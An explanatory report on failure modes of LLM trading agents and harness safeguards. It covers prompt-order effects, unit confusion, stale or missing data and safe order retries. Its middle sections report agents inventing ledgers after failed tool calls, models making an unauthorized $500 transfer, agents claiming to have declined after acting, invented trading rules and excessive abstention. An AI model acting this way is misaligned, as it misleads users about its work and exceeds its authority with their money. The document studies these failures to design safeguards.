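Before the launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times over about three weeks and tested the versions on simulated customers and replayed market scenarios. In one version, the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and the model mentioned fees in 3% of its reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards a decision. In the next version, the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph, and the figure rose to 74%. Barton and colleagues report that the model, the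 wording and the market were unchanged.

An agent can mention the fee in its reasoning without changing its order, so the team treats this figure as a measure of how prominent the fee was. But other tests showed an effect on trading. At one stage, fees were the main reason given in 32.5% of the decisions to do nothing. That share fell below 10% when the team put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%. After paying 2.3% to buy and 2.3% to sell, an agent needs a price rise of about 4.8% to break even, so the fee matters, but a fee that looks prohibitive by itself may be small beside the expected move.

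The order of instructions also affected which one the agent followed. A customer's high-priority strategy was supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade. When the override came after the guidance, the guidance still blocked trading in 68.6% of the decisions to observe. The team fixed this by putting the override first.

Moving a paragraph is therefore a change to a trading agent's strategy, and it calls for the same tests as a change to the code. The evidence comes from one model, and Barton and colleagues used another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the reasons in the traces. Still, the jump from 3% to 74% is too large for ordinary labelling errors to explain.

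### Soft numbers read as rules

In the same tests, the team tried to control how often agents traded by writing a different minimum rate of observing into the prompt for each level of the activity slider. The minimums were meant as rough guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, traded in 8.3% of their turns, compared with 12.9% at level 4 and 10.7% at level 3.

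A customer who moved the slider from 3 to 5 would have got an agent that traded less. Barton and colleagues restored the intended order by removing the percentages and describing the levels in comparative terms. In the live market, where the prompt stayed fixed, agents traded on 2.8% of turns at the lowest setting and 16.8% at the highest.

The phrase "allocate up to 33%" caused a similar error. It was meant as a maximum, but some agents treated 33% as the target for each token and kept trading to get back to it. Each trade incurred a fee of 2.3% of the amount traded. An agent whose trades over a week add up to the value of its portfolio therefore pays 2.3% of that value in fees, even if none of the trades improves its position.

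In the early tests, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that the agents had invented, with names such as "Rule A". The rate fell to 3% after the team removed legalistic wording from the prompt, told the model to treat its earlier decisions as context and not precedent, and forbade made-up thresholds. The team made these changes together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed.

*Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026) reports a related problem with exact numbers. Collodel asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play 30 traders who read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. The aim was to predict market volatility from how much the traders disagreed. A second model repeatedly rewrote the prompt to improve the results.

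The first rewrite added an instruction that disagreement should reflect the transcript's ambiguity, and the correlation with actual volatility rose from 0.47 to 0.57 on conferences held back for testing. The next rewrite set numerical targets, such as a spread of 1 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for a clear transcript, and the correlation dropped to 0.37. It recovered to 0.48 when a later version included an instruction not to aim for a specific spread. The exact targets probably caused some of the drop, but they weren't the only problem, because a fifth version with no targets and a more elaborate scoring scheme reached only 0.35.

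Some numbers in a trading prompt are strict rules, however, such as a customer's 25% maximum position. Ordinary code should enforce these limits, and the prompt can then express preferences in words rather than numbers.

### Rewording the whole prompt

Collodel also tested rewording directly, with 15 variations of the central-bank prompt. Ten made small changes, such as "optimize returns" for "maximize profit", or listed the levels of risk aversion in a different order. Five rewrote larger parts, for instance in formal academic language. The study ran each variation once on the same 30 press conferences and calculated a reliability score:

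G = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(prompt)]

Here σ²(between) is the signal, the variance in simulated disagreement from one conference to another, and σ²(prompt) is the variance between different prompt wordings for the same conference. A score of 1 would mean that wording made no difference. The scores were 0.655 for forecasts of three-month interest rates, 0.595 for two-year rates and 0.548 for ten-year rates.

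Between a third and almost half of the variation seems to come from wording, but this share includes random variation, because the model's replies were partly random and each wording was run only once. The scores are therefore lower bounds. When Collodel repeated the original prompt unchanged, the reliability of a single run was between 0.1 and 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of conferences, but it gives no evidence that rewording the prompt changed the replies more than running it again did.

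That result contrasts with DX Terminal Pro, where moving the fee sentence from the middle of a long prompt to the top had a large effect. Most of the 15 variations replaced words with synonyms and kept the structure. Collodel also cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle formatting changes altered performance by up to 76 percentage points. Tests of trading agents should therefore include layout changes as well as synonyms.

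### Numbers as text and as charts

Alpha Arena's models received only lists of numbers. Nof1's Zhang, quoted by ForkLog, called this deliberately difficult because "LLMs do not handle numerical time series data well". Drawing the prices as a chart might help, since many models can also read images.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knows Geometry Better than Algebra*, compared the two formats in Agent Trading Arena, a simulated market with at least nine agents and three invented stocks. The agents set the prices by trading with each other, so the models couldn't rely on remembered price histories. When given the data as text, the models tended to focus on individual values and miss percentage changes. They also gave too much weight to recent prices, even when the prompt stressed the earlier ones.

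Both models that could read images did better with charts, and best with charts and text together:

| Model | Return with text | Return with charts | Return with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 24.0% |

Ma and colleagues found the same order in a two-month test on real Nasdaq stocks, where GPT-4o earned 8.7% with text, 9.9% with charts and 12.2% with both. The models date from 2024, and returns are an indirect measure of how well a model reads numbers. In the simulated market, each agent's profit also depended on the others' mistakes. A daily review of past trades helped GPT-4o more than charts did, raising its text-only return from 13.0% to 33.7%.

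Recall, a company that runs contests between trading agents, reported a less clear result from a live trial in its newsletter, *In the Arena*. In the trial, which began on December 30, some agents received only chart images, while others with the same models and capital received the full market data. After a week, the chart-only agents had traded less and earned more per position, but the agents with full data did better after adjusting for risk. The best full-data agent, based on DeepSeek, had a Sortino ratio (excess return divided by the size of downward swings) of 2.53, nearly twice that of the best chart-only agent.

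One week is too short to settle the question. A chart also shows the direction of a price well but not its exact value, which an agent needs to calculate an order. Giving the model both the chart and the list of prices avoids that problem. It also provides a partial check on reversed data, because a rising line on the chart would contradict a list that the model had read as falling.

### When the name changes the decision

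If two assets have identical prices, volumes and histories, swapping their names should usually leave the decision unchanged. The DX Terminal Pro team tested this on memecoins with MEMEbench. According to Barton and colleagues' summary, the team rebuilt scenarios from live trading and rotated 383 names through them in 18,560 model calls. The models chose tokens with animal names more often than others. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

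The models sometimes cited market data in their explanations even when the coin's name had influenced their choice, so someone who read only the explanation would have missed the bias. A preference for animal names isn't necessarily irrational, because a memecoin has little besides its name to attract buyers, and dog-themed coins have been among the most successful. It would still be a problem for a customer who had asked the agent to trade on price and volume alone.

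The names of ordinary companies can also affect a model's judgment. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier research on this, including a 2023 study in which Glasserman and Lin found that a company's name and a model's general knowledge of the company can interfere with the model's judgment of whether news is good or bad. In backtests, a familiar name can also lead the model to recall history it has memorized, a problem that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise as well.

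To hide company identities, *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) replaces each ticker with a code, so AAPL becomes STOCK_0026, and removes names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" from the news. This stops the model from buying a stock simply because it is Apple, although the paper doesn't claim to block every leak. An unusual product or a well-known sequence of events could still identify a company.

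Hiding a company's name also removes legitimate information, such as that the company sells oil and will gain from a rise in the oil price. To isolate the name's effect, a tester can swap it for another from the same industry and keep the rest of the input fixed. In live trading, the harness has to replace the code that hides the company with its real ticker before sending the order, and an error in the table matching codes to tickers would make it buy the wrong stock.

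### Percent, decimals and basis points

A quarter of an account can be written as 25%, 0.25 or 2,500 basis points, and the number alone doesn't show which unit it uses. If the model writes the number in one unit and the order tool reads it in another, the order is wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Suppose that an agent manages $20,000 and has to enter the share of the account to invest:

| Intended share | Number entered | How the tool reads it | Resulting order |
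|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ($5,000) | 0.25 | 0.25% | $50 |
| 25% ($5,000) | 25 | 25 times the account | $500,000 |
| 0.5% ($100) | 0.5 | Half the account | $10,000 |

The broker would reject the $500,000 order. The $50 order is wrong but does little harm. The $10,000 order is the dangerous one because the account can pay for it and a position worth half the account is bold but possible. The order would also pass a check that the number lies between 0 and 1.

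The same confusion can make a stop-loss trigger too early or never. A customer who buys at $50 and wants to sell after a 5% fall needs a stop at $47.50. If the agent enters 0.05 and the tool expects a percentage, the stop is set at $49.975, and almost any fall will trigger it. If the agent enters 5 and the tool expects a decimal, the stop would be 500% below the purchase price. No price can fall that far, so unless the tool rejects the number, the position is unprotected.

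Misread units can also cause a mistaken trade or a missed one. If a feed reports a 0.3% fall as −0.3 and the model treats the number as a fraction, it would read a 30% fall and wrongly trigger an instruction to buy after a 2% fall. If the feed reports a 2.2% fall as −0.022 and the model treats the number as a percentage, it would read a 0.022% fall and wouldn't buy.

Real prompts mix units. In Nof1's sample prompt, the account's return appears as a percentage, 2.59%, while bitcoin's funding rate appears as a decimal, 8.2948e-06 (about 0.00083%). The funding rate sets a regular payment between traders who bet on a rise and traders who bet on a fall. Nof1 doesn't report any error from this mixture. In a later prompt, the rate is 1.25e-05 and the bitcoin position is worth $68,731.65, so the payment is about 86 cents. If the feed gave the same rate as a percentage, 0.00125, and the model took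 it for a decimal, it would calculate a payment of about $86.

DX Terminal Pro's public documentation gives ranges for some settings that use basis points. For example, a customer's slippage tolerance can be from 10 to 5,000 basis points (0.10% to 50%). If an app entered 2 to mean 2%, the value would fall below the range and the error would show. If it entered 10 to mean 10%, the value would be within the range but would set the tolerance to 0.10%. Many trades would then fail because the price had moved by more than that. A failed purchase is fairly safe, but an agent trying to sell during a crash could be stuck with its position.

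Errors can arise even when the unit is clear. In one of Nof1's trials, a small Qwen 3 model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take its profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)". A 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486, and the planned price was only 0.3% above the purchase price. When the model later reread its plan, it found that the two figures didn't match and held the position instead of taking the profit. The conflict would not have arisen if the model had supplied only the percentage and the harness had calculated the price.

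Times need the same care. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about a tool whose description gave "1h ago" as a default start time. Agents copied this into their calls, but the tool rejected it because it accepted only other formats, such as "-1h". Those rejections made the fault visible, but a trading agent that confuses New York time with London time gets data for the wrong hour without an error.

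A harness can prevent most of these errors by putting the unit in each field's name, such as "position_percent", and converting every feed to the same units before the model sees it. It can also show the model each order in plain terms before sending it, such as "Buy $10,000 of Norwell Pumps, 50% of the account." An agent that meant to invest $100 may then notice the mistake. The model may also miss the error again, so a separate cap on order size is still necessary.

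## Missing, empty and stale data

When data is missing or out of date, a trading agent has to notice the problem and then adjust what it does. These are separate abilities. In several tests, models noticed and mentioned a fault but still used the bad data. Only one of the studies below removed data from a trading agent. The others tested general tool-using agents or models answering financial questions, and they often used models older than those in use in December 2026.

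### What a gap looks like

Data feeds don't always label a gap as a gap. An agent trading Norwell Pumps, the invented company from the earlier test, might receive any of the following:

| What arrives | Innocent explanation | Fault that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A trading volume of 0 | Nobody has traded the stock today | The feed writes 0 when it has no figure |
| An empty list of news stories | Nothing has happened | The search failed or used the wrong name |
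| A price last updated an hour ago | The stock rarely trades | The feed has frozen |
| A list of 100 past trades | The account has made 100 trades | The tool returned only the first 100 |

Public databases often return incomplete or wrong data without reporting an error. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests to 15 public research APIs. When they asked for more records per page than the service allowed, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter list and reported success. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large. The rates may differ for brokers and market data, but a trading agent that received only 100 of its 300 past trades and calculated its holdings from them would also get the wrong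 answer.

How old a price can be before it causes trouble depends on the strategy. If prices follow a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the delay:

typical error = σ × √(t/T)

Here σ is the stock's typical move over a full trading session, T is the length of the session (390 minutes in the US), and t is the age of the price. For a stock that typically moves 2% in a session, a price that is five minutes old is off by about 0.2%, and one that is an hour old by about 0.8%. Neither error matters much to an agent that adjusts its portfolio once a month. But an agent told to buy after a 2% fall could easily buy, or fail to buy, because of the 0.8% error.

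The harness can calculate the age of a price from its timestamp, but an old timestamp doesn't prove that the feed has failed. If Norwell's price last changed at 10:02 and other stocks are still updating, Norwell probably hasn't traded since. If every stock stopped at 10:02, the feed has probably frozen.

### Faults that arrive without an error message

AgentCheck, the testing software described earlier, has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. Mazumder and Lia gave the same fixed replies to five agents. Two used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in different harnesses.

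| Agent's model | Failed calls (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Most of the failed calls produced a timeout or an error code, but the bad data came with no error. It was stale, empty, contradicted by another tool, or about a different question. An agent had to point out the defect to pass. Every agent did worst on the bad-data group, and together they passed 95 of its 200 runs, compared with 184 of 200 for each of the other groups.

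Stale data was about equally hard for all five agents. Each passed between 4 and 6 of the 10 scenarios. DeepSeek's higher total came mainly from other kinds of bad data, such as empty results, where it passed 9 of 10 scenarios while GPT-4.1 mini and Llama passed 1 each. A model that is better overall may therefore be no better at spotting old data, but with only ten scenarios of each type, this finding is tentative.

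In one scenario, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The altered reply gives 1.21 billion and labels it as the 2011 census figure. Three agents presented this as the current population. DeepSeek pointed out that the figure was old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure. India's approximate population may well be in a model's training data, but a stock's price from five minutes ago can't be, so a trading agent that receives an old price has to rely on the timestamp or fetch another price.

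Mazumder and Lia required agents to treat an empty result as a lack of data, not as a negative finding. An agent that searches for news of fraud at Norwell and gets an empty list should report that it found no stories, not that there is no fraud, especially if the same search normally returns a dozen stories about the company.

Mazumder and Lia also tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest model. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data fell from 4 to 3. A second request doesn't help if it returns the same old value. All the fixes together raised the score on empty results from 1 to 7 but left stale data at 3. They suggest adding timestamp checks to the harness to catch stale data.

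### Trading without news or company figures

The one direct test on trading agents comes from Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*. Their agents traded 20 large US stocks from March 3 to June 30, 2025, starting with $100,000. Each day, the agents normally received prices, up to five recent news stories per stock, and fundamentals (company figures such as market value, dividend yield and the ratio of price to earnings). Chen and colleagues then removed the news, and after that the fundamentals as well:

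| Model | Return with everything | Without news | Without news or fundamentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.2% | −1.2% | −3.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both sources matter to the agents. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the same agent's return varied at least as much when nothing was missing. Over three runs with the same number of stocks, the standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, while the largest drops in the table are 1.3 and 2.2 points.

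The test also measured only returns, so it doesn't show whether the agents noticed that anything was missing. An agent that noticed might have placed smaller orders or told the user that it was trading without news. A tester could compare order sizes with and without news and check whether the agent's explanations mention the gap. Removing the news halfway through a run would also be useful, because it is closer to an outage and the agent's earlier prompts would give it a reason to expect news.

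### Invented ledgers

Some agents fill gaps with made-up data. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Milsom (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent 12 office tasks, such as adding up a client's assets or calculating capital gains. The agent needed files from a document store and a customer database, but often got a login page or a "not found" error instead. In several tasks, it then made up a ledger or account balances and carried on.

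The agent had received an error, but its report contained only plausible numbers, so readers could not tell from it that anything had failed. In a trading system with several model roles, an analyst could pass an invented balance to the trader in the same way.

Milsom ran each task with brief instructions and again with detailed ones that gave exact file paths, column names and often a list of steps. With the detailed instructions, the agent invented data much less often and passed 34 of 49 checkpoints (69.4%) instead of 24 (49.0%). When asked to add up a client's assets, the agent with brief instructions never opened the three files it needed and passed one checkpoint out of five. With exact paths, it passed all five. The average cost per task fell from about 14 cents to 12 because the agent wasted fewer calls.

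The detailed instructions also told the agent to use local copies of the files, so part of the improvement may have come from easier access. The study tested one 2024 model on 12 tasks, so the exact percentages won't carry over to current trading agents. But the remedy is easy to implement. A harness can fetch the account balance from the broker and put it in the prompt, so the agent never has to search for it. The harness can also reject an order if the balance or price it relies on doesn't appear in any tool reply.

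### Questions that can't be answered

In early 2025, *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues) tested 24 models on 220 questions about US companies' annual reports. To see whether the models would decline when they lacked the information needed to answer, the researchers sometimes attached the wrong report or none at all. OpenAI's o3-mini coped best with misspelled questions, unfamiliar wording and badly scanned documents, but it fabricated an answer in 41% of the cases where it should have declined.

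Almost all the models did worse with no report than with the wrong one. o3-mini responded properly 67% of the time when it had the wrong report and 51% of the time when it had none. It responded properly to a missing or wrong report in 63% of cases when it had to answer a question, but in 27% when it had to write something, such as a blog post. This could be a problem for trading systems that require an analyst role to write a report on every stock every day, whether or not there is anything to base it on.

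All of these models are now old. Kamble and colleagues work for the company Writer, whose own finance model came first in their combined ranking. One Qwen model did well on both measures, so the results don't show that a robust model has to fabricate.

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the missing information harder to spot. They took exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese and removed a condition needed for a unique answer, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method. They tested 15 models on 2,020 questions, including the originals.

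The English scores mostly rose when a necessary condition was removed from the questions, even though this should make a question harder. GPT-5.1-mini, for example, went from 80.6% to 89.0%. These scores don't measure whether a model noticed the gap, because the scoring still counted one option as correct and a model could earn the mark by guessing the missing condition. Dai and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happened.

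Another version replaced the correct option with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini's score fell to 68.2% in English and 30.6% in Chinese. Dai and colleagues also checked whether models that chose "none of the above" could identify what was missing. GPT-OSS-120B chose it for 89.1% of the English questions but identified the missing condition in only 20.7%, with an average stated confidence of 95.7%. Fin-R1-7B, a much smaller model trained for finance, chose it for 84.5% and identified the missing condition in 42.5%. The exact levels should be read with some caution because three of the open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, have identical published scores on the two versions in both languages.

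A trading agent can choose HOLD without understanding what is wrong with its data, because HOLD is always available and usually looks prudent. A harness can guard against this by requiring the agent to name the missing or stale field whenever it abstains. Ordinary code can then check whether that field is missing or stale.

### Tasks in pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other differs by one change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

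Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but only 59.1% of those where they should have declined. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones.

The scores depended heavily on the kind of problem. These four kinds have close equivalents in trading:

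| Problem | Trading equivalent | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | Two feeds give different prices | 28% | 40% |
| Missing detail in the request | The customer doesn't say how many shares to buy | 51% | 69% |
| Failure of an essential tool | The agent can't look up its holdings | 56% | 76% |
| No suitable tool | The broker offers no way to place the order | 67% | 97% |

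Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem in the test. In one example, a file's label gives its version as 2024, but the official register gives 2025. In trading, stale data often creates this kind of conflict, because the old price in one feed disagrees with the new price in another.

Liu and colleagues sorted the results by what the agent did and what it told the user. When the agent should have declined, it did so properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it took no action but didn't clearly decline or ask for clarification, which a trading customer would find hard to tell from a decision to hold. In the remaining 2.6%, it acted and then told the user it had declined.

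That last failure is rare but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to check for an order. Other agents discovered the problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A trading agent could make the same mistake by selling one stock to buy another before checking that it has a price for the second.

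Agents sometimes noticed a problem but went ahead anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that they lacked a tool needed to verify a payment, then made the $500 transfer without authorization. On tasks where the problem could be discovered only during the work, the agent had already received a tool reply containing the evidence in 74% of failures.

The agents were also no more careful when a mistake could lead to a wrong action, such as sending an email or a payment, than when they only had to provide information. They declined correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of the information-only tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be more cautious when its next step is to place a real order.

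### Answering despite a warning

Dip and colleagues distinguished more directly between noticing a fault in the data and declining to answer. They asked agents to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server returned a wrong count, for example by ignoring one of the conditions, and repeated it whenever the agent asked again. Without any safeguard, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs.

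Nothing in the reply showed that it was wrong, so Dip and colleagues had the harness send extra queries to check it. For any two conditions A and B that are each either true or false, the counts must satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose an account has 40 orders in Norwell, of which 12 are open. A working tool returns 12 open orders, 28 that aren't open and 40 in total. If the tool ignores the filter for open orders, it returns 40 each time, and the first two counts don't add up to the total. The harness can then detect that something is wrong, although it can't determine the correct count.

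Dip and colleagues then varied what the harness did with this knowledge. It could warn the agent, warn it and add a prompt saying that it may answer "cannot be determined", or withhold the doubtful count and reject any answer that hadn't passed the check. The table gives the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong answer:

| Models | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | Count withheld |
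|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The warning alone barely changed the open models' error rate, although their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Many of the agents seem to have given a number only because the prompt didn't offer an alternative, since the open models' error rate fell from 70.1% to 18.2% once it allowed them to abstain. Even then, one open model gave a wrong answer in 59% of runs.

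Agents gave wrong answers 73.3% of the time when the prompt urged caution and allowed them to abstain but came with no check. They needed both a reason to doubt the count and permission to abstain. A trading prompt that accepts only BUY, SELL or HOLD doesn't let the agent answer "cannot be determined". Adding that option is a small change to the harness and may prevent some bad trades.

Withholding the count prevented the most errors, but under faults it also reduced the open models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% and left the user with no count in 95.8% of runs. Some agents had been finding the right number another way, and the safeguard stopped most of them. When nothing was wrong with the data, accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

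The check also misses some faults. On six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some wrong counts still satisfied the equation. Dip and colleagues also had the harness repair bad counts instead of withholding them. On the new faults, it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

A good check can help an agent answer correctly, not just abstain. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. The harness compared each request with the API's published list of filters and rejected unknown names before sending the request. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The rejection exposed an otherwise silent error, which the agent could often correct. A trading harness can also check the filters an agent uses to search its orders and holdings.

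### Guessing by frontier models

Frontier models also guess when the missing information is something they would have to remember. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. It reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly:

guess rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

In an undated set of results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%, and an overall score of 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. The overall score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining, and a model with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers gets zero. If the score is simply the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined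 about 9%. It would then have given a wrong answer, instead of declining, on roughly 73% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The test measures what models remember, not how they handle an empty data feed, but a customer choosing a model for a trading agent still has some reason to consider this rate as well as accuracy.

A guess is harder to catch when the agent doesn't mention that data was missing. Suppose an agent can't open the file that lists the stocks a customer refuses to own. If it picks a suitable stock from memory and doesn't mention the file, the order looks normal, and the customer may learn of the problem only when the agent buys a stock on the list. The harness can record every failed or empty tool reply and add it to the agent's report, so the customer learns that the file couldn't be opened even if the agent doesn't mention it.

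### When abstaining becomes too frequent

A model that knows the answers to only 10 questions out of 100 and declines nearly all the rest would have a very low guess rate but little practical value. In the results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest guess rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The overall score therefore counts correct answers as well as wrong ones. Since equal numbers of the two produce a score of zero, a guess pays off on average when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold for a trade depends on the money at stake. Let G be the expected gain if the data is right, L the expected loss if it is wrong, and q the probability that it is wrong. If the account holds only cash, so that waiting costs nothing beyond the missed gain, the agent should abstain when:

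q > G / (G + L)

If a trade would gain $20 on good data and lose $500 on bad data, the agent should abstain when the chance of bad data is above 20/520, or about 4%. An agent that is 95% sure of its data should therefore abstain. The formula doesn't hold for an account with open positions, where not trading can also lose money.

Frequent abstention is also a problem when faults are rare. In one test, Dip and colleagues showed a language model the extra queries and had it judge each result. It flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of clean ones. If a judge with the same rates checked 10,000 trading decisions, 1% of them based on bad data, it would flag about 82 of the 100 bad decisions and about 1,376 of the 9,900 good ones. Roughly 94% of its warnings would be false alarms. A customer who had to review them all would probably start approving the flagged decisions without reading them, or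 turn the warnings off.

The effect was stronger when Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves. Wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%, but on tasks with no fault, the share of correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that the models mostly refused to answer. A test that included only faulty data would have shown the improvement but not the drop in correct answers.

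The best balance between preventing errors and avoiding false alarms depends on how often the data fails. Dip and colleagues estimated how the open models would perform if a quarter of tasks had a fault. With the count withheld, the agents would answer 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. With no safeguard, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Good market data should fail far less often, so a safeguard would prevent fewer errors and its false alarms would matter more.

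Models with similar scores can also make different errors. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired score, but Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have declined. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. A customer whose agent only suggests trades might prefer Gemini, while one whose agent trades without approval might prefer Opus.

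A harness can reduce unnecessary abstention by blocking only the decisions that depend on the missing or stale data. If a news search for Norwell returns nothing, the agent can still carry out an instruction based only on price and mention the gap in its report. If Norwell's price is an hour old, the harness can block new purchases of the stock, leave existing stop-loss orders in place, and let the agent keep trading stocks with fresh prices.

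## Tool errors, malformed replies and outages

A broker's server may fail to answer a trading agent, refuse its request or send a reply that the harness can't read. These faults usually produce an error, so they are easier to notice than silent ones. The agent still has to decide whether to retry, and repeating an order can buy the same shares twice. The controlled evidence in this section comes from general tool-using agents, and the incidents come from three trading systems that ran in 2026, mostly with simulated money.

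### Which errors justify a retry

Brokers typically answer a request with a three-digit status code and some JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a field name. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s usually mean a fault in the request, and those in the 500s mean a fault on the server. If no reply arrives within the time the harness allows, the request times out and there is no code.

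The right response depends on whether the agent was asking for data or placing an order:

| Fault | Request for data | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, lost connection or server error (500s) | Wait and try again | Find out whether the order went through before trying again |
| Rate limit (429): too many requests | Wait and try again | Wait, then check that the trade still makes sense at the new price |
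| Refused access (401 or 403) | Fix the login or permission first | Fix the login or permission first |
| Request uses an old field name (often 400) | Correct the request and send it | Correct the request and send it |
| Reply contains malformed JSON | Try again, then treat the data as missing | Find out whether the order went through before trying again |

Most of these rules match *Idempotency & retries*, a guide for developers from the American broker tastytrade. Server errors call for caution because a request that returns a code in the 500s may still have succeeded, according to *General REST API Information* from the crypto exchange Binance.

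tastytrade recommends waiting longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness so that many programs don't all return at once, and capping the number of attempts. Binance automatically bans internet addresses that keep sending requests after a rate-limit warning. A ban in the middle of a trading day could leave an agent unable to cancel its orders or sell.

When a changed field name makes the broker reject a request, the error is visible. A changed name in a reply is harder to spot. For example, if a feed renames "last_price" to "lastPrice", a harness that still looks for the old name finds nothing and may pass the model a blank or a zero.

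The model can also write malformed JSON itself. If the harness catches this before sending anything, it can safely ask the model to write the call again.

### How a retry can buy twice

Suppose an agent with $20,000 sends a market order for 100 shares of Norwell Pumps at about $50, and the request times out. The agent sees the same timeout whether the order never reached the broker, filled but the reply didn't get back, or is still on its way.

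If the order was lost, sending it again buys the intended 100 shares. Otherwise, the agent ends up with 200 shares, worth half the account. The account can pay for both orders, so the broker has no reason to reject the second. Repeating a sale can be worse, because an agent that holds 100 shares and sells 100 twice ends up short 100 shares if the account allows short selling.

In a Binance forum thread, *How is exclude duplicate order execution by API?*, a developer reported that an ordinary trading program got no response to an order and tried again, and that Binance executed both requests.

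tastytrade tells developers to check the account's orders before retrying, and to resubmit only if the order isn't there. This works if the order was lost, or if it filled and already appears in the list, but not if it is still on its way.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't remove this risk. Suppose an agent whose order was lost would always send it again within a time T. Let λ be the delay before a completed order appears in the list, and δ the time the original order takes to go through. The agent will buy twice if:

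δ > T + λ

Until it resends, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the order had been lost, so it makes the same decision. If the broker guaranteed that every request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the agent could avoid the duplicate by waiting for Δ + λ before checking. Li notes that few services document such a limit, and the price may move during the wait.

### What an order identifier can prevent

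A unique order identifier lets the agent retry an order without knowing whether the first attempt went through. The harness creates and saves the identifier before sending the order, then includes it in every retry. If the broker enforces identifiers, it executes only one order for each. Etherfuse's service, for example, responds to a repeated identifier with code 409 and a message that the order already exists.

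In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) set out the possible results of a retry for software tasks. The same reasoning gives these totals for an order of 100 shares, with a row added for checking first:

| Response to the timeout | Order was lost | Order is still on its way | Order has filled |
|---|---|---|---|
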